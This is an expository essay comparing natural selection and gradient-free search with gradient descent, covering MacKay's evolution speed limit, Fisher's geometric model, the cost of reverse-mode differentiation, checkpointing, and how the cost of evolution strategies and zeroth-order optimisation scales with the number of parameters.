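G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances, acts like a learning rate but can also change the direction of the step. Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 0.4 and a covariance of 0.3, and the selection gradient is +0.5 for the first and −0.1 for the second. The first trait rises by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The second rises by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.11, even though selection on that trait alone favours a decrease. The population still moves uphill, but in a direction skewed towards the trait combinations with the most heritable variation.

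Natural selection can't change a population without variation. The mathematical post *information geometry 16* shows that the square of the rate at which a population learns information equals the variance of its fitness, so a population whose members are all equally fit learns nothing.

### Mutating a single network

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result without a population, for one network that mutates repeatedly. Each mutation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. The algorithm always keeps a mutation that doesn't raise the loss, and keeps one that raises it by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU). A higher β makes this rule stricter, and at infinite β the algorithm rejects every mutation that raises the loss.

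When mutations are tiny, the loss around the network is nearly a tilted plane, so half of the mutations lead downhill. The strict rule keeps only those. Their components perpendicular to the gradient cancel on average, leaving a mean downhill move of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per attempt. Averaged over many runs, the network follows gradient descent with steps of fixed length. With a finite β, it follows ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

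The experiments matched the proof. A network with 90 parameters learned to reproduce a sine wave, and the average of 1,000 mutating runs stayed close to the path of gradient descent. The researchers compared all the weights after gradient descent had taken a million very small steps and each mutating run had tried ten million mutations. For a network with 7,489 parameters in eight hidden layers, the average of 100 mutating runs was essentially the same network as gradient descent produced.

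Individual runs wander a great deal around this average, however. In the larger network, a typical accepted mutation is about 87σ long, but only about 0.8σ of that points downhill. In a test with finite β, the average of the runs resembled gradient descent, but individual runs bore little resemblance to it. SGD is noisy too, but its noise comes from the choice of training examples, whereas these mutations scatter equally in every direction.

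The proof also assumes that the loss is a fixed function of the parameters, and that mutations are small enough for the slope to predict their effect. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as mutating a network's layout or letting members of a population communicate, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Natural selection often breaks the assumption of a fixed loss, because an organism's fitness depends on rivals, predators and parasites that are also evolving.

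### How much a population learns per generation

Even if evolution moves in the right direction, we need to know how far it moves in each generation. The physicist David MacKay calculated this in 1999 for a simple model in which a genome is a row of switches, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

Suppose a genome has 100 million switches, three-quarters of them already good. Without recombination, each offspring is a copy of one parent with a few random flips. The flips create the differences between offspring that selection acts on, but three out of four turn a good switch bad. If k switches flip per offspring on average, selection adds √k good switches per generation, while the flips themselves cause a net loss of k/2. The overall gain is greatest at k = 1, where it is half a switch per generation.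 The length of the genome doesn't appear in the calculation, so a longer genome improves no faster.

With recombination, each offspring takes each switch at random from one of its two parents, so offspring differ by thousands of switches without any new damage. Their fitness has a standard deviation of about 3,400, and the fitter half average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selection raises the population's average by about 2,700 good switches in one generation. This gain grows with the square root of the genome's length, and that square root is 10,000 here.

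| | Without recombination | With recombination |
|---|---|---|
| Good switches gained per generation, when 75% are good | 0.5 | 2,700 |
| Generations needed to go from half good to nearly all good | 100 million | 25,000 |

If we count each switch as roughly one bit, we get the usual summary of MacKay's result, which is that a population gains about one bit per generation without recombination and about the square root of the genome size in bits per generation with it. At least in this model, Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of a handful of bits therefore fits a population without recombination much better than our sexually reproducing ancestors.

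The model's assumptions favor evolution, though. Every switch contributes independently, and the population must have at least about 10,000 members. It must also start with both versions of nearly every switch, because recombination can't restore a good version that everyone has lost. Real selection also has to remove harmful mutations, and *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argues that most selection does only that. The essay puts the limit for mammals at one bit per generation, even with sex. Its author later found MacKay's reasoning persuasive and wrote a simulation to test it. The amount of information the simulated population could maintain did not grow with the square root of genome size, for reasons the author did not fully understand.

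*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) revisits a still lower limit that Worden derived in 1995, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. His limit also allows for sexual reproduction, but it measures the information expressed in some part of an organism's body or behaviour, whereas MacKay counts good switches.

### More traits, fewer helpful mutations

MacKay's switches can each improve without disturbing the others. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher considered the opposite case, in which every mutation affects every trait. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* sets out his geometric model formally. An organism with n traits is a point in n-dimensional space. Its environment defines one best point, and the organism's fitness falls as its distance z from that point grows. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a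 random direction and helps only if the organism ends up closer to the best point.

For large n, the chance of that is approximately

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With mutations a tenth as long as the remaining distance, the chance falls like this:

| Number of traits | Chance that a mutation helps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 6% |
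| 10,000 | 1 in 3.5 million |

In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a random move is sideways, and moving sideways takes the organism further from the best point. Very small mutations avoid this problem, so close to half of them help, however many traits there are. Whitelam's proof also requires mutations to be very small. But a very small mutation brings very little benefit even when it helps, and chance usually eliminates it before it can spread.

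Orr (2000) combined the two effects in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* and found that, for mutations of the same size, the rate of adaptation declines at least as fast as 1/n. Even when mutations are small enough for half of them to help, the useful part of each is proportional to 1/√n. This factor affects the rate twice, because a smaller benefit makes a mutation less likely to spread and improves the population less if it does. Orr called this decline a cost of complexity, and it was considerably larger than Fisher's analysis had suggested.

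The usual reply is that real mutations don't affect every trait. Biologists call a mutation pleiotropic if it affects several traits. Many mutations affect only a module, which is a small group of related traits. In the model in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, the chance that a mutation helps depends on the number of traits in its module, not the total number of traits.

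Suppose an organism has 10,000 traits in modules of ten, and only one module needs improving. One mutation in a thousand affects that module, but 44% of those help, so about one mutation in 2,300 is useful. If every mutation affected every trait, only one in 3.5 million would be. This advantage depends on fairly large mutations. With very small ones, the loss from mostly hitting the wrong module cancels the gain from leaving other traits alone, and Orr's 1/n scaling remains.

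Data suggest that nature departs from Fisher's assumptions in other ways. *The adaptive space of complexity* describes a genomic test of those assumptions, which concluded that pleiotropy had actually promoted the evolution of complexity. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that complex organisms take smaller steps than simple ones towards a fixed best point, but larger steps when a changing environment keeps moving that point. Helpful mutations are rarer in complex organisms, so the distance to the best point has more time to grow before one arrives, though the larger steps don't necessarily mean faster adaptation.

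Orr also suggested that an adapting species has an effective number of dimensions. If that number is much smaller than the number of traits, complexity slows adaptation less.

### Learning to vary usefully

Modules themselves evolved, so evolution may get better at evolving. Biologists call a population's capacity for useful change its evolvability. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolution can use information from past selection to direct later changes. They base this on formal links between evolution and learning theory.

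The mechanism works through the genes that switch other genes on and off. When selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it also favours stronger links between the genes behind them, so later mutations tend to change both traits at once. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, compare this to a neural network that strengthens a connection when that improves its output. In the terms of Lande's equation, selection has altered G, the matrix that determines which way the population can evolve easily. *Evolutionary Connectionism* cites an analysis by Pavlicev and colleagues in which selection on a gene controlling the correlation between two traits brought their variation into line with the direction of selection.

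Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether such a system can prepare for environments it has never encountered. They simulated a network of genes that initially produced 4,096 different bodies equally often. Eight of these were insect-like targets built from the same few parts. They evolved a population of these networks while switching the target among three of the eight. They then started the evolved networks from random gene activity and recorded which bodies developed.

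Under some conditions, the networks only memorised the three targets. When the researchers added noise to the environment or penalised connections between genes, the networks also tended to produce targets that selection had never favoured. Similar measures help neural networks avoid overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. The gene networks failed to find the common structure when the environment switched very quickly or very slowly.

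The mutations in this experiment were still blind in the biologists' sense, but their effect on the body had changed. That change helps only if new environments resemble old ones in structure. Selection can't act on a benefit that hasn't happened yet. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that biologists still dispute whether selection improves evolvability systematically or whether the improvements are a by-product that could as easily have been reductions.

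*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) proposes a source of adaptation other than selection. Networks of genes, chemical reactions or species may settle into useful arrangements by themselves. Natural selection would then sometimes preserve those arrangements rather than produce them.

### What the likeness implies about speed

Natural selection happens wherever things make copies of themselves and differ in how many copies they leave. People who call it a dumb, slow algorithm often mistake it for a program that an engineer could replace with a better one. The pace of selection depends heavily on what is being copied. Large animals pass on their genes once a generation, bacteria can also take in genes from other bacteria, and computers copy code in seconds. Code can also produce new code by computation, in which case the variation may not be blind. The history of life is therefore a poor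 guide to how quickly selection would act on software.

In MacKay's model, much of evolution's slowness comes from the length of a generation. With recombination, 25,000 generations of 20 years each take half a million years. If a computer ran each generation in one second, the same process would take about seven hours. It would be no more efficient, though, because with 20,000 offspring per generation, it would still have to test 500 million genomes.

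Lande's and Whitelam's results concern the direction of movement, not the number of trials needed to find it, so they don't remove this difference. In MacKay's model every switch contributes independently to fitness, so a single calculation of the slope for each switch would show which way to set all 100 million of them. Selection needs half a billion trials because each genome provides only a total score. The gradient has less of an advantage in a real neural network, because the parameters interact and the slopes change after each step.

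## What a whole gradient costs to compute

The comparison with MacKay's model treated the slopes for all 100 million switches as a single calculation. That is fair only if computing them all takes little work. If each slope took as much computation as scoring another genome, a search without gradients could use the same computing power to score 100 million more genomes.

In 1982 the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe wrote that computing a function of n variables together with its gradient usually takes 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. He called it a common misconception that the ratio is about n + 1. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes his remark and adds that the point was still not widely understood thirty years later.

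Gradients take little compute because of a technique called automatic differentiation. It treats a program as a long list of elementary operations, such as single additions and multiplications, and uses the chain rule of calculus to combine their slopes. Under this rule, slopes multiply along a chain. If q rises twice as fast as p, and f rises three times as fast as q, then f rises six times as fast as p.

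### Three slopes from one backward pass

Take the function f = (x × y + z) × y, with x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4. A computer evaluates it in three operations:

| Operation | Value |
|---|---|
| p = x × y | 6 |
| q = p + z | 10 |
| f = q × y | 30 |

This is the forward pass. In a neural network, x, y and z would be parameters and f would be the loss.

The backward pass goes through the same operations from last to first, and works out how fast f changes with the inputs of each one:

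1. **f = q × y.** A small rise in q raises f by y = 3 times as much, so the slope for q is 3. A small rise in y raises f by q = 10 times as much, so the slope for y is 10 so far.
2. **q = p + z.** A rise in p or z raises q by the same amount, so p and z both get q's slope, 3.
3. **p = x × y.** A rise in x raises p by 3 times as much, so the slope for x is 3 × 3 = 9. A rise in y raises p by 2 times as much, which adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the slope for y and makes it 16.

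The gradient is therefore 9 for x, 16 for y and 3 for z. Ordinary calculus gives the same values, since f multiplies out to xy² + yz and its slopes are y² = 9, 2xy + z = 16 and y = 3.

Because y affects f by two routes, the backward pass added the two contributions. It also computed the slope for q only once and reused it for all three inputs, which is where the saving comes from.

Finite differences, the nudge-and-divide method, would have needed four evaluations of f, one at the starting point and one for each input, and would have given only approximate slopes. Raising y by 0.1 changes f from 30 to 31.62, for an estimated slope of 16.2. A smaller nudge gives a better estimate, until the nudge is so small that the computer's rounding errors make the estimate worse.

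### Why the number of outputs matters

The backward pass above is an example of reverse-mode differentiation. Forward mode starts at the other end. It picks one input and calculates, alongside each value, how fast that value changes with the chosen input:

| Chosen input | Slope of p | Slope of q | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| y | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each row takes a separate pass, so forward mode needs one pass per input. But each pass gives the slope of everything the program calculates. If the program returned q as a second output, the same three passes would also give its slopes, 3, 2 and 1. Reverse mode needs one pass per output, so it would need another backward pass starting from q.

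*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) gives the operation counts for differentiating a function with n inputs and m outputs. Forward mode takes n × c times as many operations as the function itself, and reverse mode takes m × c times as many, where c is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. Training a network involves d inputs, the parameters, and one output, the loss, so forward mode takes d × c times as many operations as computing the loss, while reverse mode takes only c times as many.

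Baydin and colleagues also timed the methods on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. The times are multiples of the time needed to evaluate the formula itself:

| Method | 8 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 6.9 | 28.6 |
| Forward mode | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Reverse mode | 2.2 | 2.0 |

### The cheap gradient principle

The flat bottom row illustrates the cheap gradient principle. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, states it as a theorem. If a program calculates f in T elementary operations, another program can calculate f and its whole gradient in at most C × T operations. The constant C depends on which elementary operations the program may use, but not on the function or the number of inputs.

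The proof works by counting steps. Each elementary operation has only a few inputs, and the backward pass does a fixed amount of work for each one. The total work therefore grows with the length of the program, regardless of how many parameters it has.

The value of C depends on what one counts. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that C is 3 for functions built from the four arithmetic operations, counting only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. The bound of 6, from a textbook by Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther, is based on a broader count, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

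The usual estimate is that a neural network's backward pass takes about twice as much computation as its forward pass. Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying weights by their inputs. For each such multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two, one to find the slope for the weight and one to find the slope for the input. Computing both the loss and the gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

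For a network with 7 billion parameters, the comparison looks like this:

| Method | Passes needed | Cost in forward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 7,000,000,001 forward | About 7 billion | Approximate |
| Forward mode | 7 billion, each about twice the usual cost | About 14 billion | Exact |
| Reverse mode | One forward, one backward | About 3 | Exact |

If a forward pass takes a tenth of a second, reverse mode computes the gradient for one step of gradient descent in 0.3 seconds, while finite differences would take 22 years.

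The ratio of 2 billion to one overstates the disadvantage of practical search methods, because none of them measures all 7 billion slopes before taking a step. An evolution strategy with 300 offspring runs 300 forward passes per step, which is about 100 times the computation needed for a gradient. Those passes produce 300 numbers instead of 7 billion, so the resulting direction is rougher.

Reverse mode calculates slopes with little computation, but calculating all the curvature takes far more. The full Hessian of this network has 49 quintillion entries, and the standard methods for calculating it take about d times as much computation as evaluating the function. Researchers can still measure curvature along selected directions, because multiplying the Hessian by one chosen direction takes only a few passes. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* says that methods based on first derivatives became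 the main tool for problems with very many variables because first derivatives take so little computation.

### A method with many inventors

The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described reverse mode in his master's thesis in 1970. He wanted to know how rounding errors in each step of a calculation affect the final result, which depends on how fast the result changes with each intermediate value. He didn't present reverse mode as an efficient way to calculate gradients, and it attracted little attention until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

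Others reached the same idea while working on different problems. Ostrowski had used it about five years before Linnainmaa to model chemical processes, and control theorists had a version for systems that change continuously over time. In 1980 Bernt Speelpenning wrote the first software that applied it automatically to ordinary programs. Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky proved the general theorem in 1984, and in 1986 Rumelhart and his colleagues made backpropagation famous as a way to train neural networks. Griewank rediscovered reverse mode in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient took much more computation than the function itself.

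### The price in memory

The backward pass in the example used the values x = 2, y = 3 and q = 10, so the computer had to keep them after the forward pass. In the worst case, the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of operations in the program. When a network only has to produce a score, the computer can discard each layer's output once later layers have used it, but during training it normally keeps all the outputs. For large networks, memory can be a more serious limit than the extra arithmetic.

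Checkpointing reduces the memory needed by recalculating some of the values instead of storing them. Suppose a network has 100 layers, and the computer saves only every tenth layer's output. When the backward pass reaches a block of ten layers, the computer runs that block forward again from the saved output, uses the results and discards them. This way it holds about 20 layers' outputs at a time instead of 100. The recalculation adds about one forward pass, so computing a gradient takes as much work as four forward passes instead of three.

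*Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) brought this technique to deep networks in general. Saving at intervals of about √N in a network of N layers, as in the example, makes memory grow with √N instead of N. More recalculation can save more. *Per Astronomix ad Astra* (2026), which describes a simulator for gas in space, gives the formula for calculations that proceed in steps. With c checkpoints, and no step run more than r times, the longest calculation that can be reversed has

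(c + r)! / (c! × r!)

steps. With ten checkpoints and at most four runs of each step, that comes to 1,001 steps.

Checkpointing leaves the gradient exact (*Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models*, 2026). *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) describes it as standard in large-scale training. Memory limits therefore increase the computation a gradient needs, but by far less than a factor of d.

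### A slope in one random direction

Forward mode needs little memory because it has no backward pass. A single pass can find the exact slope of f along any direction, including a random one, not just along a single input. In *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022), Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues tried to train networks with just one such slope per step.

Their method is the zeroth-order recipe with an exact slope along the random direction v instead of an approximate one. They call the result a forward gradient. For the function above, with each component of v set to 1 or −1, the possible results are:

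| Direction v | Slope along v | Forward gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 28 | (28, 28, 28) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 22 | (22, 22, −22) |
| (1, −1, 1) | −4 | (−4, 4, −4) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 10 | (−10, 10, 10) |

The other four directions are the reverse of these and give the same results. None of the four estimates is close to the true gradient, but their average is exactly (9, 16, 3). The estimate is unbiased because averaging keeps each parameter's own slope and cancels the contributions of the other parameters. Unlike a random mutation, a small enough step against a forward gradient never raises the loss, because multiplying by the slope reverses any direction in which the loss falls.

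Baydin and colleagues tested the method on recognising handwritten digits. In a network with about 1.9 million parameters, a forward-gradient step took about 60% as long as a backpropagation step. With a small learning rate, the two methods reduced the loss almost equally per step. With a learning rate ten times larger, forward gradients reached backpropagation's best result in about a fifth of the time. They took about half the time on a convolutional network.

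These results are better than one might expect from a single random direction, but they don't show that the method scales. Both methods used the same learning rate, and backpropagation might have worked with a much larger one. The researchers also ran networks with up to 100 layers, but measured only time and memory. Forward gradients' advantage in time per step shrank to less than 20%, and the implementation of forward gradients used as much memory as backpropagation.

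Skipping backpropagation also wouldn't save much time. Across their trained networks, a step with backpropagation took 2.2 to 4.4 times as long as running the network alone. Even if the derivative took no time to compute, each step would be only a few times faster, and a poor direction can easily add enough extra steps to outweigh that gain.

In *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?*, Fournier, Rivaud and colleagues (2023) argued that the main difficulty is choosing a direction, because random guesses are rarely good in high dimensions. They attached small auxiliary networks to parts of an image-recognition network and used the gradients of these local losses as guesses, which worked far better than random noise. Knowing the exact slope along a direction is evidently not enough without some information about which direction to choose.

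### When the principle applies

The cheap gradient principle applies when there is a single number to improve. Computing separate gradients for 1,000 outputs generally requires 1,000 backward passes. Training avoids this because the loss is a single number.

It also requires a program in which every operation can be inspected and has a slope that takes little computation to find. Many networks don't fully meet this requirement. A common component called a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero and no single slope there. Careless handling of kinks can give wrong answers. The function |t| − |t| is always zero, but a program that uses a slope of 1 for the first |t| at t = 0 and −1 for the second will calculate a slope of 2. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* cites work by Bolte and Pauwels showing that the slopes software returns at kinks are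 still good enough to prove that stochastic gradient descent converges.

When the score comes from a physical measurement or someone else's closed software, a search has no list of operations to run backwards and has to rely on scores. The same is true of natural selection, because an organism's fitness depends on a body and an environment that nobody has written down as a program. Even when a program exists, an exact gradient can be useless, for instance when the objective is flat almost everywhere.

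A training run is itself a program. Its final loss is a single number that depends on choices such as the learning rate, so reverse mode can in principle differentiate through the whole run if the computer can store or recalculate the intermediate values.

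## How the cost of search without gradients grows with the number of parameters

With 7 billion parameters, an evolution strategy with 300 offspring needs about 100 times the computation of a gradient step, compared with about 2 billion times for finite differences. Whether the evolution strategy is worth the extra computation depends on how much a step in its rough direction lowers the loss.

### How closely random directions match the gradient

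The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along the first axis, a random direction of length 1 has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine of the angle between the random direction and the gradient is the first coordinate, so its typical size is 1/√d.

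An evolution strategy does better by averaging N random directions, each weighted by its score. If the perturbations are tiny, the loss around the parent is nearly a tilted plane, and each score depends only on the slope along that direction. Take a gradient of length 1, and let a be the part of a perturbation that lies along it. Then a is also the slope, so the weighted perturbation contributes a × a along the gradient. That is never negative and averages 1. In each of the other directions, the contributions are positive as often as negative, and averaging N of them leaves a random remainder of about 1/√N. There are d − 1 such remainders, all at right angles, so by Pythagoras their combined length is about √(d/N). The cosine between the average and the gradient is therefore about

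1 / √(1 + d/N) = √(N / (N + d))

| Parameters | N = 1 | N = 30 | N = d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 0.000012 | 0.000065 | 0.71 |

When there are as many perturbations as parameters, the average comes within about 45 degrees of the gradient, regardless of the number of parameters. With 30 perturbations and 7 billion parameters, it is 89.996 degrees away, almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient.

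### What a rough direction is worth

A sideways step isn't useless, but it has to be short. Suppose the loss is a round bowl, with the same curvature h in every direction, and its gradient has length g. A step of length s in a direction with cosine c to the downhill one lowers the loss by

c × g × s − h × s² / 2

The best step length is s = cg/h, which lowers the loss by c²g²/(2h). A gradient step has c = 1, so the rough step lowers the loss by only c², or N/(N + d), times as much.

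With 300 offspring and 7 billion parameters, that is one part in 23 million. Each step also takes 100 times as much computation, so the total disadvantage is about 2.3 billion to one, almost exactly the same as for finite differences. In a round bowl, then, skipping most of the measurements saves no computation overall, because each step takes less computation than with finite differences but the search needs proportionally more steps.

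The number of offspring hardly affects the total work as long as it is far below d, because doubling it doubles both the work and the progress per step. The main benefit of a large population is that many computers can score offspring at the same time.

### Keeping the better of two

Rechenberg's original evolution strategy uses even less information, because it only checks whether one offspring has a lower loss than its parent. We can calculate its best possible speed on a spherical loss, which is the squared distance from the best point.

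Let the current distance be R and the mutation's length be s × R/√d, where s is a number we can choose. With many parameters, almost all of the mutation is sideways, which adds s²R²/d to the squared distance. The small part that points towards the best point subtracts 2szR²/d, where z is a random number from a standard bell curve. The offspring wins if z is greater than s/2. Averaging over all trials, with failures counting as no progress, gives:

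| s | Chance that the offspring wins | Average share of the remaining distance covered per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.04/d |
| 1.2 | 27% | 0.20/d |
| 3 | 7% | 0.09/d |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.01/d |

Short mutations often help but make little progress, while long ones rarely help. Fisher's geometric model has the same trade-off. With d parameters, the best mutation length covers about 0.2/d of the remaining distance per trial on average, so halving the distance takes about 3.5d trials. For 7 billion parameters, that is 24 billion trials, or more than 75 years at a tenth of a second each. Gradient descent with the right learning rate reaches the bottom of this bowl in one step.

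A search can't set s directly, because R is unknown. Rechenberg proposed adjusting the mutation size until about one offspring in five improves on its parent, which on the sphere gives progress of 0.19/d per trial, nearly the best possible. In *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (2018), Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers analysed a version that multiplies the mutation size by a fixed factor after each success and divides it by the fourth root of that factor after each failure. They proved that the expected number of trials needed to get within a given distance of the optimum grows in proportion to d.

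Part of their proof covers an ideal search that always moves the best distance along each random direction. This raises the average progress only to about 0.5/d. So on this loss, knowing the slope or the best step length improves progress by a modest constant factor but doesn't remove the dependence on d.

A number of trials proportional to d is still far smaller than the number of possible combinations. With ten possible values per parameter, 7 billion parameters have 10 to the power of 7 billion combinations. Local search doesn't have to try them all because each trial starts from the best setting so far. *Gradient-free stochastic optimization of derivatives under strong convexity* (Akhavan, Louati and Tsybakov, 2026) makes a similar distinction for noisy measurements. The number of measurements needed can grow exponentially with the dimension if a method can't use earlier results to choose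 where to measure, but polynomial growth is possible if it can.

### Guarantees for convex losses

Theorists have extended these results from round bowls to convex losses. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A convex loss may be lopsided, but it has no poor local minima where a search could get stuck.

*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) studies the nudge-and-divide recipe with one random direction per step, assuming that the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes only gradually. If the nudges are tiny, the estimate equals the gradient on average, but its average squared length can be d + 4 times the gradient's, with nearly all of it perpendicular to the gradient. The method therefore has to take steps about d times smaller. Nesterov proved that it needs at most on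 the order of d times as many steps as gradient descent, and the journal version (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2015) keeps this conclusion.

Nesterov also tested the prediction on a function that theorists use as a hard case for gradient methods. To reach the highest accuracy in the test, gradient descent took 7,654 steps. The random method took about 31,055 × d steps on average over 20 runs, which differed from one another by less than 1%. The ratio between the two methods is about four times the predicted factor of d, and Nesterov thought this was probably because he chose a cautious step size.

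These are upper bounds, so a better method might avoid the factor of d. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which applies to every possible method.

### When the scores are noisy

The earliest lower bounds discussed here assume noisy scores, like those a network gets when each evaluation uses a different random batch of data. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, found that being able to score two settings on the same sample makes a large difference to a search.

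Suppose nudging the parameters changes the loss by 0.001, while the loss typically varies by 0.1 from batch to batch. If we measure the loss before and after the nudge on the same batch, most of that noise affects both measurements equally and cancels when we subtract one from the other. With different batches, we would have to average about 20,000 comparisons just to bring the noise down to 0.001.

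Duchi and colleagues counted how many samples a method needs to bring the expected loss within ε of the minimum. They assumed a convex loss with a limited slope and a bounded region of allowed settings. Ignoring constants, the requirements are:

| Observed for each sample | Samples needed | For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full gradient | 1/ε² | 100 |
| The loss at two settings | d/ε² | 1 million |
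| The loss at one setting | d²/ε² | 10 billion |

No method can improve on the middle row by more than a constant factor across all such losses. A search that scores N random directions on each sample, instead of one, needs about 1 + d/N times as many samples as a gradient method. This factor is one over the squared cosine from the start of the section, so the simple geometry gives the right answer here too. The penalty becomes small only when N approaches the number of parameters.

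Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, assumed that the noise is independent in every evaluation and that the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, which normally makes its minimum easy to find. With noisy gradients, the error after T measurements falls in proportion to 1/T, but with noisy scores it can't in general fall faster than √(d/T), where d is the number of parameters. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many gradients or a hundred times as many scores.

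Their result depends on where the minimum lies and where the search may look. The hard examples in the proof put the minimum at the corner of a small box that the search may not leave. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) reaches a faster rate for quadratic losses by assuming that the minimum lies away from the edge, or that the search may look slightly beyond it.

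Jamieson and colleagues also proved a bound for methods that only learn which of two settings is better. If each comparison is correct with a fixed probability above one half, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error by a constant factor is proportional to d, as on the sphere.

### When the scores are exact

Without noise, a method might extract far more information from each score than a single slope, because an exact score has unlimited decimal places and can depend on every parameter at once. Earlier lower bounds did not rule this out for randomized methods on convex losses that may have kinks.

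Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, excluded it in July 2026. Their theorem covers convex losses that change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, on a ball of radius 1. The method may choose each point using all earlier answers and may make random choices. To get within ε of the minimum with a probability of at least one half, it needs at least

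c × d × m / log(m) queries, where m = min(d, 1/ε²)

for some constant c, provided that d is large enough and ε small enough. Known methods come close to this bound, so only logarithms and constants remain in dispute.

When ε is above 1/√d, which the paper calls the low-accuracy regime, m equals 1/ε². Subgradient methods, which use gradients where they exist and a valid slope wherever there is a kink, need on the order of 1/ε² queries for such losses. A score-only method therefore needs d times as many queries, up to logarithmic factors. For 7 billion parameters, this regime covers every ε above 0.000012. At ε = 0.01, a subgradient method needs on the order of 10,000 queries and a score-only method needs trillions.

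At higher accuracy, the bound levels off at about d² queries. Kerger independently proved a bound of about d² at ε proportional to 1/√d, but only for deterministic methods.

The factor of d arises because a score reveals much less than a gradient. In the proof, Zhang and colleagues hide m random directions and define the loss at each point as the point's largest inner product with any of them. To reach a low loss, a method has to point almost directly away from the sum of the hidden directions. A gradient query reveals all d coordinates of one hidden direction. A score is a single number, and the researchers proved that, on average, it can improve the method's estimate of the sum by no more than the order of log(m)/d in squared length. The squared length of the sum is about m, so the method needs roughly d × m/log(m) scores.

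At least for this class of losses, the penalty comes from receiving only one number per query, so more accurate scores, better sampling and more computation between queries can't remove it.

### When few directions matter

The proofs above apply only to losses that vary along many directions. In the round bowl, sideways movement raised the loss because the bowl curved upward equally in every direction. If most directions are flat, moving along them doesn't change the loss, so the search can take longer steps.

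For a quadratic bowl of any shape, the Hessian gives d curvatures along d directions at right angles. Repeating the step-length calculation with unequal curvatures replaces d by approximately

(sum of all d curvatures) / (curvature along the gradient)

The effective dimension can be defined as the sum of the curvatures in all directions, divided by the largest curvature. Suppose 200 directions have a curvature of 1, the gradient lies among them, and each of the other 7 billion has a curvature of one billionth. The effective dimension is then 207, and a step based on 30 perturbations makes about 13% of the progress of a gradient step. If all the directions had the same curvature, it would make only one part in 233 million of that progress. The 13% figure depends on the other directions being very flat. If each had a curvature of one millionth, the effective dimension would be 7,200, and the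 share would fall to 0.4%.

Convergence rates for keep-the-better search usually depend on the smallest and largest curvatures. For strongly convex, smooth losses, *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) proves a rate proportional to the smallest curvature divided by d times the largest, where d is the number of parameters. For quadratic losses, the sum of the curvatures again replaces d times the largest. A very small but nonzero curvature still makes the guaranteed rate slow, as it does for gradient descent.

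Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, developed this idea into a general theory. Their measure raises each of the Hessian's singular values (the sizes of its curvatures) to a power α, adds them up, and takes the largest total anywhere in parameter space. For Nesterov's random method α is 1, so the measure is the plain sum. How it grows with d depends on how quickly the curvatures shrink from the largest to the smallest:

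| Curvature in the i-th direction | Sum for 10,000 parameters | Sum for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 7 billion |
| 1/√i | 199 | 167,000 |
| 1/i | 9.8 | 23 |
| 1/i² | 1.6 | 1.6 |

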